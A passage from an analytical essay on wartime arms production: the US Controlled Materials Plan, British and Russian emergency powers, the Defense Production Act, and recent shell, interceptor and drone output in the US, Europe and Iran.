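The military programme was also too big. Wanek cites a government study from late 1941 which estimated that the economy could sustain at most $40–45 billion of defence spending a year. Roosevelt's goals for 1942 would have cost $50–55 billion. The armed forces then asked for $110 billion for 1943, which was more than any system of ratings could have fitted into the economy. The board eventually got this down to about $80 billion.

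In 1942 the board tried having each factory apply to it directly for materials. It received thousands of applications but could not easily tell which weapons each factory's parts were for. In November it announced the Controlled Materials Plan, designed mainly by Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker. The plan covered only steel, copper and aluminium, because almost every weapon needed at least one of them and a firm without metal had little use for other supplies.

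Each quarter, contractors listed the metal in their products. The Army, Navy and other "claimant agencies" added up these lists and sent the totals to the board, which compared them with expected supply and gave each agency a fixed amount. The agencies cut their programmes to fit and divided the metal among their main contractors, who passed shares to their subcontractors. Mills could accept only orders backed by an allotment. The board dealt directly with makers of common parts, such as bearings and electric motors, because these parts went into many weapons.

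Suppose mills can supply 100,000 tons of steel plate in a quarter, and tank makers, shipyards and locomotive works each hold top-rated orders for 50,000. The ratings don't show whose order to cut. Each group might get two thirds of its plate, and the tank makers might then have copper for only half their tanks. Under the plan, the Army might get 40,000 tons. If a tank takes 20 tons of plate, the Army can schedule 2,000 tanks and hand out enough steel, copper and aluminium for exactly that many.

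The plan did not take full effect until July 1943, when the Army's deliveries were already close to their eventual level, so it can't explain most of the rise in American production. It helped mainly by reducing the number of half-finished weapons waiting for parts. Much of the delay in adopting it looks like poor planning, since the government had no usable lists of its requirements in 1940 and took two years to find a workable system. The plan's calculations would have achieved little if mills had been free to sell to other buyers.

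### Britain in 1940 and Russia since 2022

Britain took much wider powers in much less time. On 22 May 1940, as German troops approached the Channel ports, Parliament passed a new Emergency Powers (Defence) Act in a single day. It let the government require people to put themselves, their services and their property at the state's disposal. Ernest Bevin, the minister of labour, could direct anyone to any job. The government also raised the tax on excess profits to 100 per cent, and in July it banned most strikes. From March 1941, workers at firms doing essential work needed an official's permission to quit, and employers needed it to sack them. In 1943 the state took over Short Brothers, which built heavy bombers, because it was dissatisfied with the management.

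The aircraft surge of 1940 was already under way when the Act passed. Beaverbrook handed the Castle Bromwich plant to Vickers two days before Parliament voted, which he could do because the state already owned it. At first, Bevin preferred persuasion and made sparing use of his power to direct workers. Compulsion mattered more from 1941, when Britain was running out of people to move into war work.

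Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 without declaring war, so the government lacked the legal powers that a state of war would have brought. A July 2022 law gave it some of those powers by letting it declare "special economic measures" for military operations abroad. Under these measures, suppliers cannot refuse state defence contracts, and the government can release materials from state reserves, reopen mothballed capacity, and impose overtime, night shifts and weekend work at selected firms. In August the government introduced special overtime rules at some defence firms. In September Russia made it a crime, punishable by prison, for managers to refuse or break defence contracts in certain circumstances.

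In March 2023 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, threatened defence managers by reading them a 1941 telegram in which Stalin said he would crush factory heads as criminals if they were late with tank hulls for Chelyabinsk.

Russian arms plants also had to raise wages sharply to draw workers from civilian firms, and in February 2024 Vladimir Putin said the defence industry had added 520,000 jobs. Craig Kennedy, a former banker who studies Russian finance at Harvard, argues that another law from the start of the invasion lets the state make banks lend to arms makers on terms it sets. If he is right, the state also raised some of the money by compulsion, somewhat as the Mefo bills had drawn on German savings. Ukraine has relied more on loosening its procurement rules to bring in small private firms.

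The effect of any one of these measures on Russian output is hard to isolate. Most big arms makers were already state-owned in 2021 and could hardly have refused an order then. Longer hours could raise output quickly at plants with idle machines, but those plants would still need workers for a third shift.

### The Defense Production Act in late 2026

The main American command powers today come from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950 for the Korean War. Three of the Act's original seven titles remain. Congress let the other four expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Those four had allowed the president to requisition property, control wages and prices, settle labour disputes, and restrict consumer and property loans.

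| Title | What it allows |
|---|---|
| I | Making firms accept government orders and fill them first; allocating scarce materials, services and facilities |
| III | Paying to create or expand production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and promises to buy |
| VII | Agreements between competitors with some protection from antitrust law; a reserve of executives for emergencies; reviews of foreign investment |

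Title I of the Defense Production Act continues the wartime system of priority ratings. A "DO" order goes ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and a "DX" order goes ahead of both. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, most of them routine. A firm that wilfully refuses one risks a fine of up to $10,000, and the person responsible risks up to a year in prison. Title I also lets the president allocate materials. In principle, this power could cut off a civilian industry's supply of metal, as happened in 1942, but presidents have hardly used it since the Cold War.

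Title III addresses the fear that kept toolmakers and car firms from expanding in 1940, that they would be left with idle plants. Jerry McGinn, a former Pentagon official, told the Senate that one of its tools, a government promise to buy a product for several years, was going unused. In *Why We Need to Address Industrial Mobilization Now*, McGinn (2025) explains that such a promise gives a firm a reason to invest its own money. But Congress had recently funded Title III with money that expired after two years, too soon for such promises. All the existing projects were ordinary purchases, and they moved slowly because the president had to sign each finding.

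Most of the Act is temporary and has lapsed at least twice in the last 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. In December 2025 Congress extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The next extension, published on GovInfo, adds ten weeks, to 11 December 2026. It was part of a stopgap budget that became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Although it extended the Act, the same law barred the Pentagon from starting new production or raising production rates above the previous year's levels.

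The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would extend the Defense Production Act by five years. Unless Congress acts by 11 December, the power to give orders priority under Title I will lapse, although the rules on voluntary agreements and foreign investment will continue. The Selective Service Act of 1948 would still let the president place compulsory orders for the armed forces and take over a plant whose owner refused.

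Presidents have broad freedom to decide what counts as defence. In 2025 Congress set aside $1 billion for purchases under the Defense Production Act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that $42 million of it went to a gas pipeline and up to $425 million to coal-fired power stations. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls the law a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy. McGinn wants to limit it to national security, partly because other uses could reduce its support in Congress.

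### Ventilators at Kokomo, 2020

The best-known recent use of the Act came early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators. Ventec Life Systems, a small company near Seattle, had a good portable ventilator but made only about 200 a month. It announced a partnership with General Motors on 20 March 2020. GM found suppliers for the parts and cleared space in a car electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana.

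On 27 March President Trump accused GM of wasting time and told his health secretary to use the Act to make the company accept a contract. The contract, awarded on 8 April, was worth $489 million for 30,000 ventilators, or about $16,300 each. It required GM to deliver 6,132 by 1 June and the rest by the end of August. GM and Ventec, with more than 1,000 people working at Kokomo, delivered the first ventilators on 17 April and the last around the end of August.

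The lead time was four weeks from the announcement of the partnership. Output then averaged about 6,700 ventilators a month over the next four and a half months, more than 30 times Ventec's previous rate. This was one of the fastest conversions on record, but also an easy one. The design already worked, people could assemble the ventilators by hand at benches, the plant already handled electronics, and the drug regulator had relaxed its rules for changing ventilator designs and manufacturing sites.

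McGinn lists the Act among the keys to success in the pandemic. It probably didn't start the work at Kokomo, since GM and Ventec were preparing the plant a week before Trump's order. The contract guaranteed them a buyer for all 30,000 ventilators, and its priority rating helped them get parts that other manufacturers were also trying to buy, though nobody can say how many weeks the rating saved. The case is better evidence that guaranteeing demand works than that forcing an unwilling firm to convert does.

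### Compulsion and money

Historians of the American war effort have had a similar argument on a larger scale. Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* gives most of the credit to businessmen such as Knudsen, who got firms to volunteer by letting them make a profit. Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* puts much more weight on public investment, regulation and the government's willingness to take over plants. Wanek credits regulation, public investment and the carmakers' adaptability.

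Chrysler signed the contract for the Detroit tank arsenal 16 months before Pearl Harbor, and Ford broke ground at Willow Run eight months before. Neither firm had been forced to, which supports the case that money drove the production surge. The government paid for about two thirds of all new wartime industrial plant and equipment, and it let firms write off much of the rest against tax over five years. In the summer of 1940, many aircraft makers would not sign contracts until Congress had changed the tax and profit rules. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that a capitalist country at war had to let business make money or business would not work.

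Yet the same firms kept building cars because they feared losing customers to rivals that had not converted. Solving this problem with more generous contracts would have been expensive, since the government would have had to outbid the profits of a booming car market. A ban solved it at once by stopping every firm on the same day, so no firm lost market share. Compulsion was also the only quick way to free the nickel, copper and rubber that civilian factories were still buying.

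The balance between spending and compulsion depends on how much of the economy is idle. Germany in 1933 and the United States in 1940 had millions of unemployed people, so money alone could bring workers and plants into use. By 1942 American industry was close to its limits, and a manufacturer with a new contract could get steel only if another buyer got less. When industry is that close to its limits, more spending mostly raises prices unless the government also decides who goes without. Compulsion could not build the plants, though. The 1942 ban on car production would have led to far fewer tanks if the government had not been paying for tank factories since 1940.

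### Who can use these powers

In the United States these powers belong to the president, who delegates many of them to cabinet secretaries. Roll Call reports that orders in March and September 2026 gave the energy and interior secretaries wider authority to finance production under the Act. The president can't create new powers in an emergency. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled six to three against him because no law authorised the seizure, and he returned the mills. In Britain ministers had to get their powers from Parliament, which could refuse to renew them. Russian law puts fewer practical limits on the president and government.

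A company, militia or faction has none of this authority. It can buy components on the open market if the sellers and export rules allow it, but it must outbid other customers, and a government can stop the sales or put its own orders first. It can build its own plants if it has the money, but even with the state's help, an American shell-loading plant took nine months to build and an aircraft factory took about 18. It would still need steel, motors and chips from outside suppliers.

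Someone who seizes a factory doesn't have to build one, but still depends on other firms for parts. The Detroit arsenal had more than 700 suppliers, and anyone who took it by force would soon have run out of transmissions or tracks unless those suppliers kept delivering. A group that gains lawful control of a government, as the Nazis did in 1933, can order the suppliers to deliver and pay them with public money.

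## Shells, missiles and drones in America and Europe since 2022

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and the countries of the European Union have had the legal authority and the money to rapidly increase weapons production, but they have used both cautiously. Civilian factories have kept their steel and workers, and American military spending has stayed a little above 3 per cent of GDP, about the share Germany spent in 1933.

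The 155-millimetre artillery shell is a good test of what this approach can achieve. It is a steel body packed with explosive, armies have used it for a century, and Ukraine soon needed far more shells than its allies could make.

### American shell targets and output

American factories made about 14,000 of these shells a month before the invasion. The Army first increased output at its existing plants. Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) reports that the plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania, went from one shift to three and ran almost around the clock. National output had doubled to 28,000 a month by November 2023 (Hurd, 2023, *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production*). It reached 40,000 in late summer 2024 and then stopped growing.

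| Target announced | Shells a month | Deadline | Output around the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 70,000 | 2025 | about 40,000 |
| November 2023 | 60,000 | Summer 2024 | about 40,000 |
| February 2024 | 75,000 | April 2025 | 40,000 |
| February 2024 | 100,000 | October 2025 | 36,000–40,000 |
| June 2024 | 55,000 | End of summer 2024 | about 40,000 |
| July 2025 | 100,000 | Spring 2026 | 36,000 |

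The 2023 targets come from Defense Daily and Hurd, the 2024 targets from Defense One and Inside Defense, and the last from Minadeo (2025), *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*. In March 2023 the Army also set a slower goal of 85,000 shells a month by 2028, which now looks more realistic than any target it announced later.

The figure of 36,000 is for March 2026 and comes from a report by the Pentagon's inspector general, which Altman (2026) quotes at length in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*. Output may have fallen since 2025, or the Army's earlier figure of 40,000 may have been the output of a good month or an estimate of capacity.

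Output rose about 2.6-fold over the whole period, doubling every three years. By comparison, American tank output doubled every 4.6 months in 1942. The inspector general counted more than 3.6 million shells that the United States had given away, sold or fired since the invasion. At 36,000 shells a month, replacing them would take more than eight years.

### The shell bodies and the Mesquite plant

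Plants in Scranton and nearby Wilkes-Barre forge steel from Ohio into hollow shell bodies, and a plant in Iowa fills them with explosive. Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026) quotes the inspector general's finding that metal parts were "the limiting factor" in reaching 100,000 shells a month. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the figures for each plant.

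| Plant | Planned bodies a month | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

The plants' monthly output of shell bodies therefore exceeded the Army's supply of finished shells by about 10,000. Some of the extra bodies may have been in transit or awaiting inspection, but the Army had also missed its goal for loading shells, so the supply of metal parts was probably not the only limit on production.

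In 2022 General Dynamics was the only American company making these shell bodies. It proposed using machines from Repkon, a Turkish company, that squeeze spinning steel into shape, rather than copying Scranton's process, which dates from the Korean War. ProPublica, which interviewed 36 current and former employees of the company or the government, found that Repkon had designed the line for an older shell made of a different steel. Nobody had shown that the line could make the newer one. The Army ordered three lines anyway, because Repkon had one ready and conventional machines would have taken longer to get.

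The first contract dates from November 2022, and the plant opened in May 2024. The Turkish machines cracked the steel or pressed it into the wrong shape, and robot arms dropped red-hot blocks and caught fire. The Army halted work on two of the lines in August 2025, after General Dynamics missed eight deadlines. The Army says the project has cost $533 million. General Dynamics is now replacing most of the Turkish machines with conventional ones and has hired a start-up to add AI software. It expects to begin production in 2027, and the Army says output will be 20,000 shell bodies a month.

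Better planning could have avoided much of this. A trial of the whole process on the newer steel would probably have exposed the problem before the Army paid for three lines. But even if Mesquite had met its target and the loading plants had kept up, output would have been only about 66,000 shells a month. Scranton used a proven process but was 20,000 shells a month short because of trouble upgrading old equipment.

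The Army now plans to add 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite and 9,000 from new suppliers to the 71,000 planned at the other three plants. It does not expect the new suppliers to be ready until December 2028, more than three years after the original deadline.

### Explosives, propellant and loading

Even with more shell bodies, other shortages would soon have limited shell production. The United States has not made TNT since 1986 and had been buying some from Ukraine and Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Army found sellers in South America, Australia and Asia. It is also paying a company co-founded by Repkon's chief executive $435 million for a new TNT plant in the United States. Another Army project was a plant for nitrocellulose, an ingredient in every ammunition propellant.

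The Army expects to be able to load 140,000 shells a month by December 2027 at new plants in Arkansas and Kansas and its existing one in Iowa. The Iowa plant still loads shells on a line from the Second World War. The Army signed a contract for a replacement in August 2025 (Chambers 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*), and builders broke ground on 15 July 2026 (Chambers 2026, *Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa*).

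Those 11 months of preparation were longer than the average of nine months it took to build an entire shell-loading plant in the Second World War. The comparison is a little unfair, because the new plant is far more automated, must meet stricter safety rules, and had not been designed when the Army signed the contract.

### The European Union's million shells

On 20 March 2023 EU governments promised Ukraine a million shells within 12 months and approved €2 billion to pay for them. The shells could come from existing stocks as well as new production. By the end of January 2024 governments had delivered 330,000, mostly from stocks, according to Euronews (2024). Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, expected the total to reach 524,000 by the March deadline. By early November it was over 980,000, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU has supplied Ukraine with over 980,000 shells, Borrell says*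 (2024). The EU passed a million later that month, about eight months late.

European capacity is harder to establish, and the official figure was probably close to double the real one. Ukrainska Pravda's *EU chief diplomat admits Union will supply Ukraine with 500,000 shells* (2024) quotes Borrell's claim that capacity had grown by 40 per cent since the invasion, to almost a million shells a year. That implies about 700,000 when the war began. But Abramovych, in *НАТО наростить виробництво артилерійських снарядів до 4 мільйонів на рік*, a report for Radio Svoboda, puts pre-war capacity at only 300,000 to 400,000, and a 40 per cent rise from there gives 420,000 to 560,000. One of Europe's largest shell makers, the German company Rheinmetall, estimated 550,000 in January 2024, according to Militarnyi's *EU Delivers 980,000 Out Of Promised 1 million Shells to Ukraine*.

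Borrell's explanation for the delay changed. Euromaidan Press' *EU pledges over 1 million ammunition rounds for Ukraine* (2024) reports that he blamed exports to other countries rather than a lack of capacity. That November he told a Ukrainian outlet that European leaders had overestimated their capacity when they made the promise. Both reasons can be true, since exports matter more when there are fewer shells.

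The EU could not order manufacturers to serve Ukraine first. The European Commission had asked for a power to give urgent orders priority, somewhat like the American Defense Production Act, but member states removed it from the ammunition law they passed in July 2023. The law's €500 million went mainly to relieving shortages further up the supply chain, with nearly three quarters paying for more explosive and propellant. Both were still a concern in October 2026, when the EU began funding further plants to make them, according to *EU begins rolling out major investments in defence industrial capacity* (Cazalet, 2026).

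Europe can build shell plants quickly when a manufacturer is sure of a buyer. Rheinmetall opened one at Unterlüss in northern Germany in August 2025, 18 months after breaking ground, and Germany signed a framework contract worth up to €8.5 billion during construction. Other governments have committed less. According to Großwald's *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year* (2026), France ordered the manufacturer KNDS in November 2026 to raise capacity at its main plant from 60,000 shells a year to 150,000 by 2029, and bought 50,000 shells at the same time. The expanded plant could make that many in four months.

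Rheinmetall has since become more cautious too. Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026) reports that the company cut its planned output from 1.5 million shells a year to about one million. Earlier that month, Rheinmetall had lowered its forecast for the year, partly because it expected customers to accept batches of artillery ammunition late, according to its investor notice *Anpassung der Gesamtjahreserwartung aufgrund wahrscheinlicher Verzögerungen bei der Beauftragung für das Boxer-Projekt* (2026).

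### The PAC-3 interceptor

The PAC-3 MSE is a Patriot air defence missile that destroys incoming missiles by flying into them. Lockheed Martin delivered about 500 in 2024 and 620 in 2025. In January 2026 it agreed with the Pentagon to raise yearly capacity from about 600 to 2,000 within seven years. If this takes the full seven years, the doubling time will be about four years. By comparison, the Army had planned to increase shell output sevenfold in less than four years.

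Production of the interceptor is growing more slowly, mainly because parts are in short supply. To hit a target moving at several times the speed of sound, each missile needs a small radar in its nose, called a seeker, and Boeing makes all of them. In 2024 officials and industry sources told Reuters that Mitsubishi, which builds about 30 of the missiles a year in Japan under licence, could double that number if it could get enough seekers. Boeing was already expanding its seeker factory but did not expect the new lines to be working until 2027.

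Rocket motors are another constraint. Mergers have left the United States with two main makers of large solid rocket motors, down from six in the 1990s, and one domestic source of the oxidiser for their propellant. No civilian factory makes anything similar enough to a seeker or a missile motor to convert quickly, so suppliers have to build and test new production lines, which they are reluctant to do for a customer who orders one year at a time. The seven-year agreement is meant to solve this, but the missiles cost roughly $4 million each, so it also commits the Pentagon to spending a lot of money that Congress has to approve.

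However, PAC-3 missile deliveries grew by 24 per cent in 2025, while shell output was flat, because Lockheed was expanding a production line that already worked.

Europe makes few missiles. Abramovych reports in *Кубілюс* that Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, said European factories built 250 cruise missiles and no ballistic missiles in 2025, while Russia built 2,000 of the two types combined.

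### Drone Dominance and LUCAS

Small drones need no forging presses and few specialised parts, and Ukraine was already making millions of them a year when the Pentagon launched Drone Dominance in December 2025. The roughly $1 billion programme is meant to buy more than 300,000 small one-way attack drones in four rounds by early 2028. Manufacturers compete in trials called Gauntlets, and the best performers win orders. In the first round, the Pentagon planned to buy 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each, for delivery by July 2026.

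By mid-June the Pentagon had accepted its first batch of drones and shipped nearly 2,000 more to the armed forces, according to *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026). Unless that first batch was very large, most of the 30,000 had yet to be delivered a few weeks before the deadline. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that a lack of components was still holding up the 11 winning companies in August. American law bars the military from buying drones with certain Chinese electronics, and China dominates the world market for small motors and batteries, so the companies were competing for parts from a few other suppliers.

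The Pentagon went ahead with the second round before manufacturers had shown they could fill the first order. In September it announced plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the new winners (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*), twice as many as in the first order.

LUCAS, a larger one-way attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed-136, started faster. SpektreWorks, a small Arizona company, developed it from a target drone and sells it for about $35,000. The Pentagon showed it publicly in July 2025. That December, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced its first squadron of attack drones, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). American forces used LUCAS in the war against Iran that began in February 2026.

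Deliveries of LUCAS drones are still small. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems to Central Command that year. More than 24,000 were counter-drone systems and just over 1,300 were one-way attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). Even if all the attack drones were LUCAS, deliveries averaged only about 130 a month.

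### Lost capacity or too few orders

One explanation for the slow pace is that the United States and Europe let their arms industries decay and can't rebuild them quickly at any price. The strongest evidence is American shell production. In April 2024 Congress provided about $6 billion for 155 mm production, twice what the Army had asked for, according to Defense Daily, but output has not grown since that summer. The United States had lost expertise as well as factories. ProPublica's sources said the Army and General Dynamics did not have enough experts who could spot defects in Repkon's machines.

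Some programmes that faced no wartime surge in demand have also failed. One contractor has delivered only 1.5 per cent of the new tank shells it was due to supply between 2021 and 2026, according to *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell* (Peck, 2026).

The other explanation is that governments never ordered enough, early enough or for long enough. The Army warned in November 2023 that it could not reach 100,000 shells a month without emergency funding (Roaten, 2023), which Congress took more than five months to pass. Congress's auditors found that no plan links munitions production and funding to what the armed forces need, according to Peck's *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns* (2026). Germany cancelled a large frigate order and delayed an armoured vehicle programme in 2026, after which Rheinmetall cut its 2030 sales forecast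 from about €50 billion to between €33 billion and €37 billion, according to Morningstar's *Arms Maker Rheinmetall Slashes Midterm Forecasts After Order Setbacks* (2026). Setbacks like these give companies good reason to wait for a signed contract before they build anything.

Heavy machines and new plants paid for in 2024 could easily take until 2027 to start producing, so the flat shell output after 2024 is weaker evidence of lost capacity than it looks. Also, no Western government has restricted civilian industry as the United States did in 1942, and nobody knows how much faster shell production would have grown if one had.

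The two explanations also overlap, since much of the capacity disappeared because governments had stopped buying. In 2020 the Army tried to develop a second American source of shell bodies by giving work to a small Pennsylvania company, which General Dynamics then bought. Blocking the purchase, or paying to keep a rival plant half idle, would have cost little compared with the billions the Army has spent since.

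A lack of orders seems to explain the late starts better than lost capacity does, but lost capacity explains more of what happened afterwards. The Pentagon placed no large order for small attack drones until 2026, four years after the war in Ukraine began to show their value. Within months of that order, the companies making the drones ran short of parts.

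## Iran: drones and missiles built under sanctions

Iranian arms makers face much tighter restrictions on parts than American drone companies do. The restrictions date from the 1979 revolution, when the United States, until then Iran's main arms supplier, became its enemy. Yet Iran has launched more than 4,900 drones and at least 2,200 ballistic missiles since the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Economics figures cited in *Iran ‘building 50 missiles a month’ in push to replenish arsenal* (Cregor, 2026).

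### From Scuds to the Shahed-136

Iran's missile industry began with imports. During the 1980–88 war, Iraq fired missiles deep into Iran, and Iran responded with Scud-Bs, Soviet-designed missiles it got from Libya and later from North Korea. According to USIP's *Iran's Missiles*, Iran fired its own version, the Shahab-1, from 1994.

North Korea kept supplying designs and equipment. Kasapoğlu's *Between Attrition and Adaptation* traces one of Iran's heavier liquid-fuelled missiles to a North Korean model. In the 1990s, Iranian engineers started work on solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch within minutes instead of hours. They introduced four longer-range versions of their first solid-fuel missile between 2015 and 2020. The Kheibar Shekan, a solid-fuel missile that can reach Israel, appeared in 2022, more than 20 years after the work began.

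State firms under the defence ministry make most of the missiles. One group of firms specialises in liquid-fuelled missiles and another in solid-fuelled ones. Their suppliers are largely separate, so damage to one group need not stop production by the other. The Revolutionary Guard, a military force separate from the regular army, operates the missiles. It has its own organisation for adapting foreign technology, according to Militarnyi's *Iran's Ballistic Missiles*.

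Iran first used drones against Iraq in 1985 and captured an American stealth drone in 2011, according to Eye on China's *Building A Drone Like Producing Nutella™*. *From Shahed to Geran*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, first used the Iranian-designed Shahed drone against Saudi Arabia in 2019. Iran's state aircraft maker has built Shaheds in Isfahan since at least 2020, according to Quwa, a defence news site.

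The Shahed-136 suited a country with limited industry. It is slow and propeller-driven, and an Iranian firm called Mado made its engine by copying a German one. Small workshops can do much of the work, and leaked company documents mention two backup sites for every drone plant, according to CSIS's *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution*. An academic in Tehran who made enquiries for Phenomenal World (2026) reported a production cost of about $4,000, while the American copy has a price of roughly $35,000. Nobody has verified the Iranian figure, but much lower wages could explain part of the difference.

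### Parts bought through intermediaries

Iran still imports electronics, machine tools, carbon fibre and propellant chemicals. *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026) uses 20 years of court and sanctions records to reconstruct how these goods arrive. An Iranian agent typically buys them through a front company in a place such as Hong Kong, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates. Separate firms often handle the payment and the shipping, so the original manufacturer may never learn where its product went.

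Much of this trade could go unnoticed among ordinary goods. CSIS reports that 95 per cent of the UAE's direct non-oil exports to Iran in 2024 were re-exports from other countries.

Sources disagree about where the Shahed's parts come from. Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, says 80 per cent of the components are American. The Washington Institute's *Iran’s Drone Strategy (Part 2)* reports that Chinese firms supply more than 60 per cent of the electronics. Both could be right if Chinese distributors are reselling American chips.

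### Missile output before and after June 2025

Just before Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, estimates of Iranian missile output differed almost fivefold. An American intelligence official put it at 50 a month, while Israeli intelligence put it at about 240.

Parkin's *Always Be Casting* explains much of the difference. Solid-fuel rocket motors have to set in concrete pits, which are visible in satellite photographs taken before the roof goes on. Parkin counted the pits at Iran's three known plants and multiplied them by the number of motors each pit could produce in a month, which gave a capacity of 136 to 217 missiles a month. Leaving out the newest lines and assuming each motor took longer to set reduced the estimate to between 62 and 95.

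The Israeli figure therefore looks like an estimate of capacity with the new lines running, while the American figure looks like an estimate of actual output. Parkin's method can't detect a shortage of chemicals or of guidance equipment, and either shortage would keep output well below capacity.

The largest plant, at Shahroud, shows how quickly Iran could expand once it had a working design. Builders started the first line in about 2011 and the second in 2017. Over about a year from spring 2024, they added enough pits to raise the national total by about 60 per cent.

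The most widely cited estimate of Iran's stock before the June war was about 3,000 missiles of all ranges, according to New Space Economy. Iran fired more than 570 of them in 12 days, and Israeli strikes destroyed others.

Israel's strikes on solid-fuel plants that June concentrated on the buildings with industrial mixers, which blend the fuel, and left most of the pits intact. In September an Associated Press report carried by PBS found that Iran was rebuilding the plants but still lacked mixers. By December an Israeli officer had told parliament that Iran had resumed large-scale production (Vilches Arguello, 2025, *Iran Accelerates Ballistic Missile Production, Israel Warns*). Recovery therefore took about six months. Either Iran replaced the mixers quickly or the lack of them limited output less than Israel thought.

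Alma Center's *Iran* reports that the Israeli military estimated the arsenal at about 2,500 missiles in February 2026, and puts output since June 2025 at dozens a month. At 50 to 100 a month, eight months of production would have added 400 to 800. If the 2,500 covers the whole arsenal, at least two thirds of those missiles had survived the June war.

### Missile output since February 2026

The 2026 campaign was much heavier. American and Israeli aircraft struck about 24,000 targets in 40 days before the ceasefire of 8 April, according to IFRI, a French research institute. *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* (Lamson, 2026) counts more than 40 ballistic missile sites, almost 20 cruise missile sites and more than 20 drone sites among the targets of strikes since 2024. This time the attackers targeted the production of guidance systems, engines, warheads and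 airframes, as well as final assembly, plants that made carbon fibre, steel and aluminium, and universities.

Iran kept firing missiles until the last hours of the war, according to Real Clear Defense's *Is Iran Rebuilding Its Ballistic Missile Production Capacity?* (2026), although JINSA, a Washington think tank, had forecast in March that it could lose the ability to fire them at Israel within a week. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* quotes the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, claiming in March that Iran could no longer make ballistic missiles. In April the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, described Iran's factories as "razed to the ground".

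By May, Israeli intelligence believed Iran had restarted limited missile production with surviving parts (The Algemeiner, 2026). The main estimates since 2025 follow.

| Date | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 50 missiles a month | American intelligence official |
| June 2025 | About 240 a month | Israeli intelligence |
| After the June 2025 war | Capacity of 136–217 a month before the strikes | Parkin, from satellite photographs |
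| February 2026 | About 2,500 in stock | Israeli military |
| May 2026 | 70 per cent of the pre-war stock left | American intelligence |
| November 2026 | Up to 50 a month, at least 1,700 in stock | Western official citing intelligence |
| November 2026 | 1,500–2,500 in stock | American officials citing low-confidence intelligence |

The stock figures are inconsistent. If Iran had 2,500 missiles in February, made 50 a month for eight months and fired 2,200, it would have about 700 left, even if bombing had destroyed none. That is less than half the lowest estimate for November. Most likely, the February figure covered only missiles that could reach Israel. The Middle East Institute uses 2,500 for those missiles and says Iran had thousands of shorter-range ones as well. Russian weapons may also have helped refill the arsenal, according to intelligence assessments in South China Morning Post's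 *How Iran used US ceasefire to replenish its depleted missile stockpiles* (2026).

Seven months after the ceasefire, the November official put output at about half the pre-war rate. That figure may overstate the recovery. Lamson thinks Iran is probably assembling missiles from parts it finished before the war, and that it could make hundreds or even thousands of weapons this way without rebuilding its plants. In August, Real Clear Defense found no significant public evidence that Iran had rebuilt its main plants or duplicated them underground. If Lamson is right, output will fall when the parts run out. If output is still 50 a month in late 2027, Iran has probably restored some of its factories and suppliers.

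If Iran built 50 ballistic missiles a month, it would need almost four years to replace those it has fired in this war. Bloomberg Economics estimates that Iranian attacks have used up at least 1,000 of the defenders' PAC-3 interceptors, about a year and a half of production.

### Drone output

The range of estimates for drones is much wider.

| Shaheds a month | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|
| About 40 | Leaked documents from a Russian delegation's visit in November 2022 |
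| 150–250 | Unnamed open-source analysts, according to Quwa |
| About 12,000 | Widely repeated claim of 400 a day, with no clear origin |

According to the leaked documents, Iran could make about 5,000 Shahed-136 engines a year but only 500 airframes. If so, the bottleneck was easy to relieve, since airframes need less specialised machinery than engines. The highest figure comes with a claim that Iran had 80,000 Shaheds in stock, which Defence Security Asia's *Iran’s 80,000-Shahed Drone Claim Raises Alarms Over a New Era* repeats.

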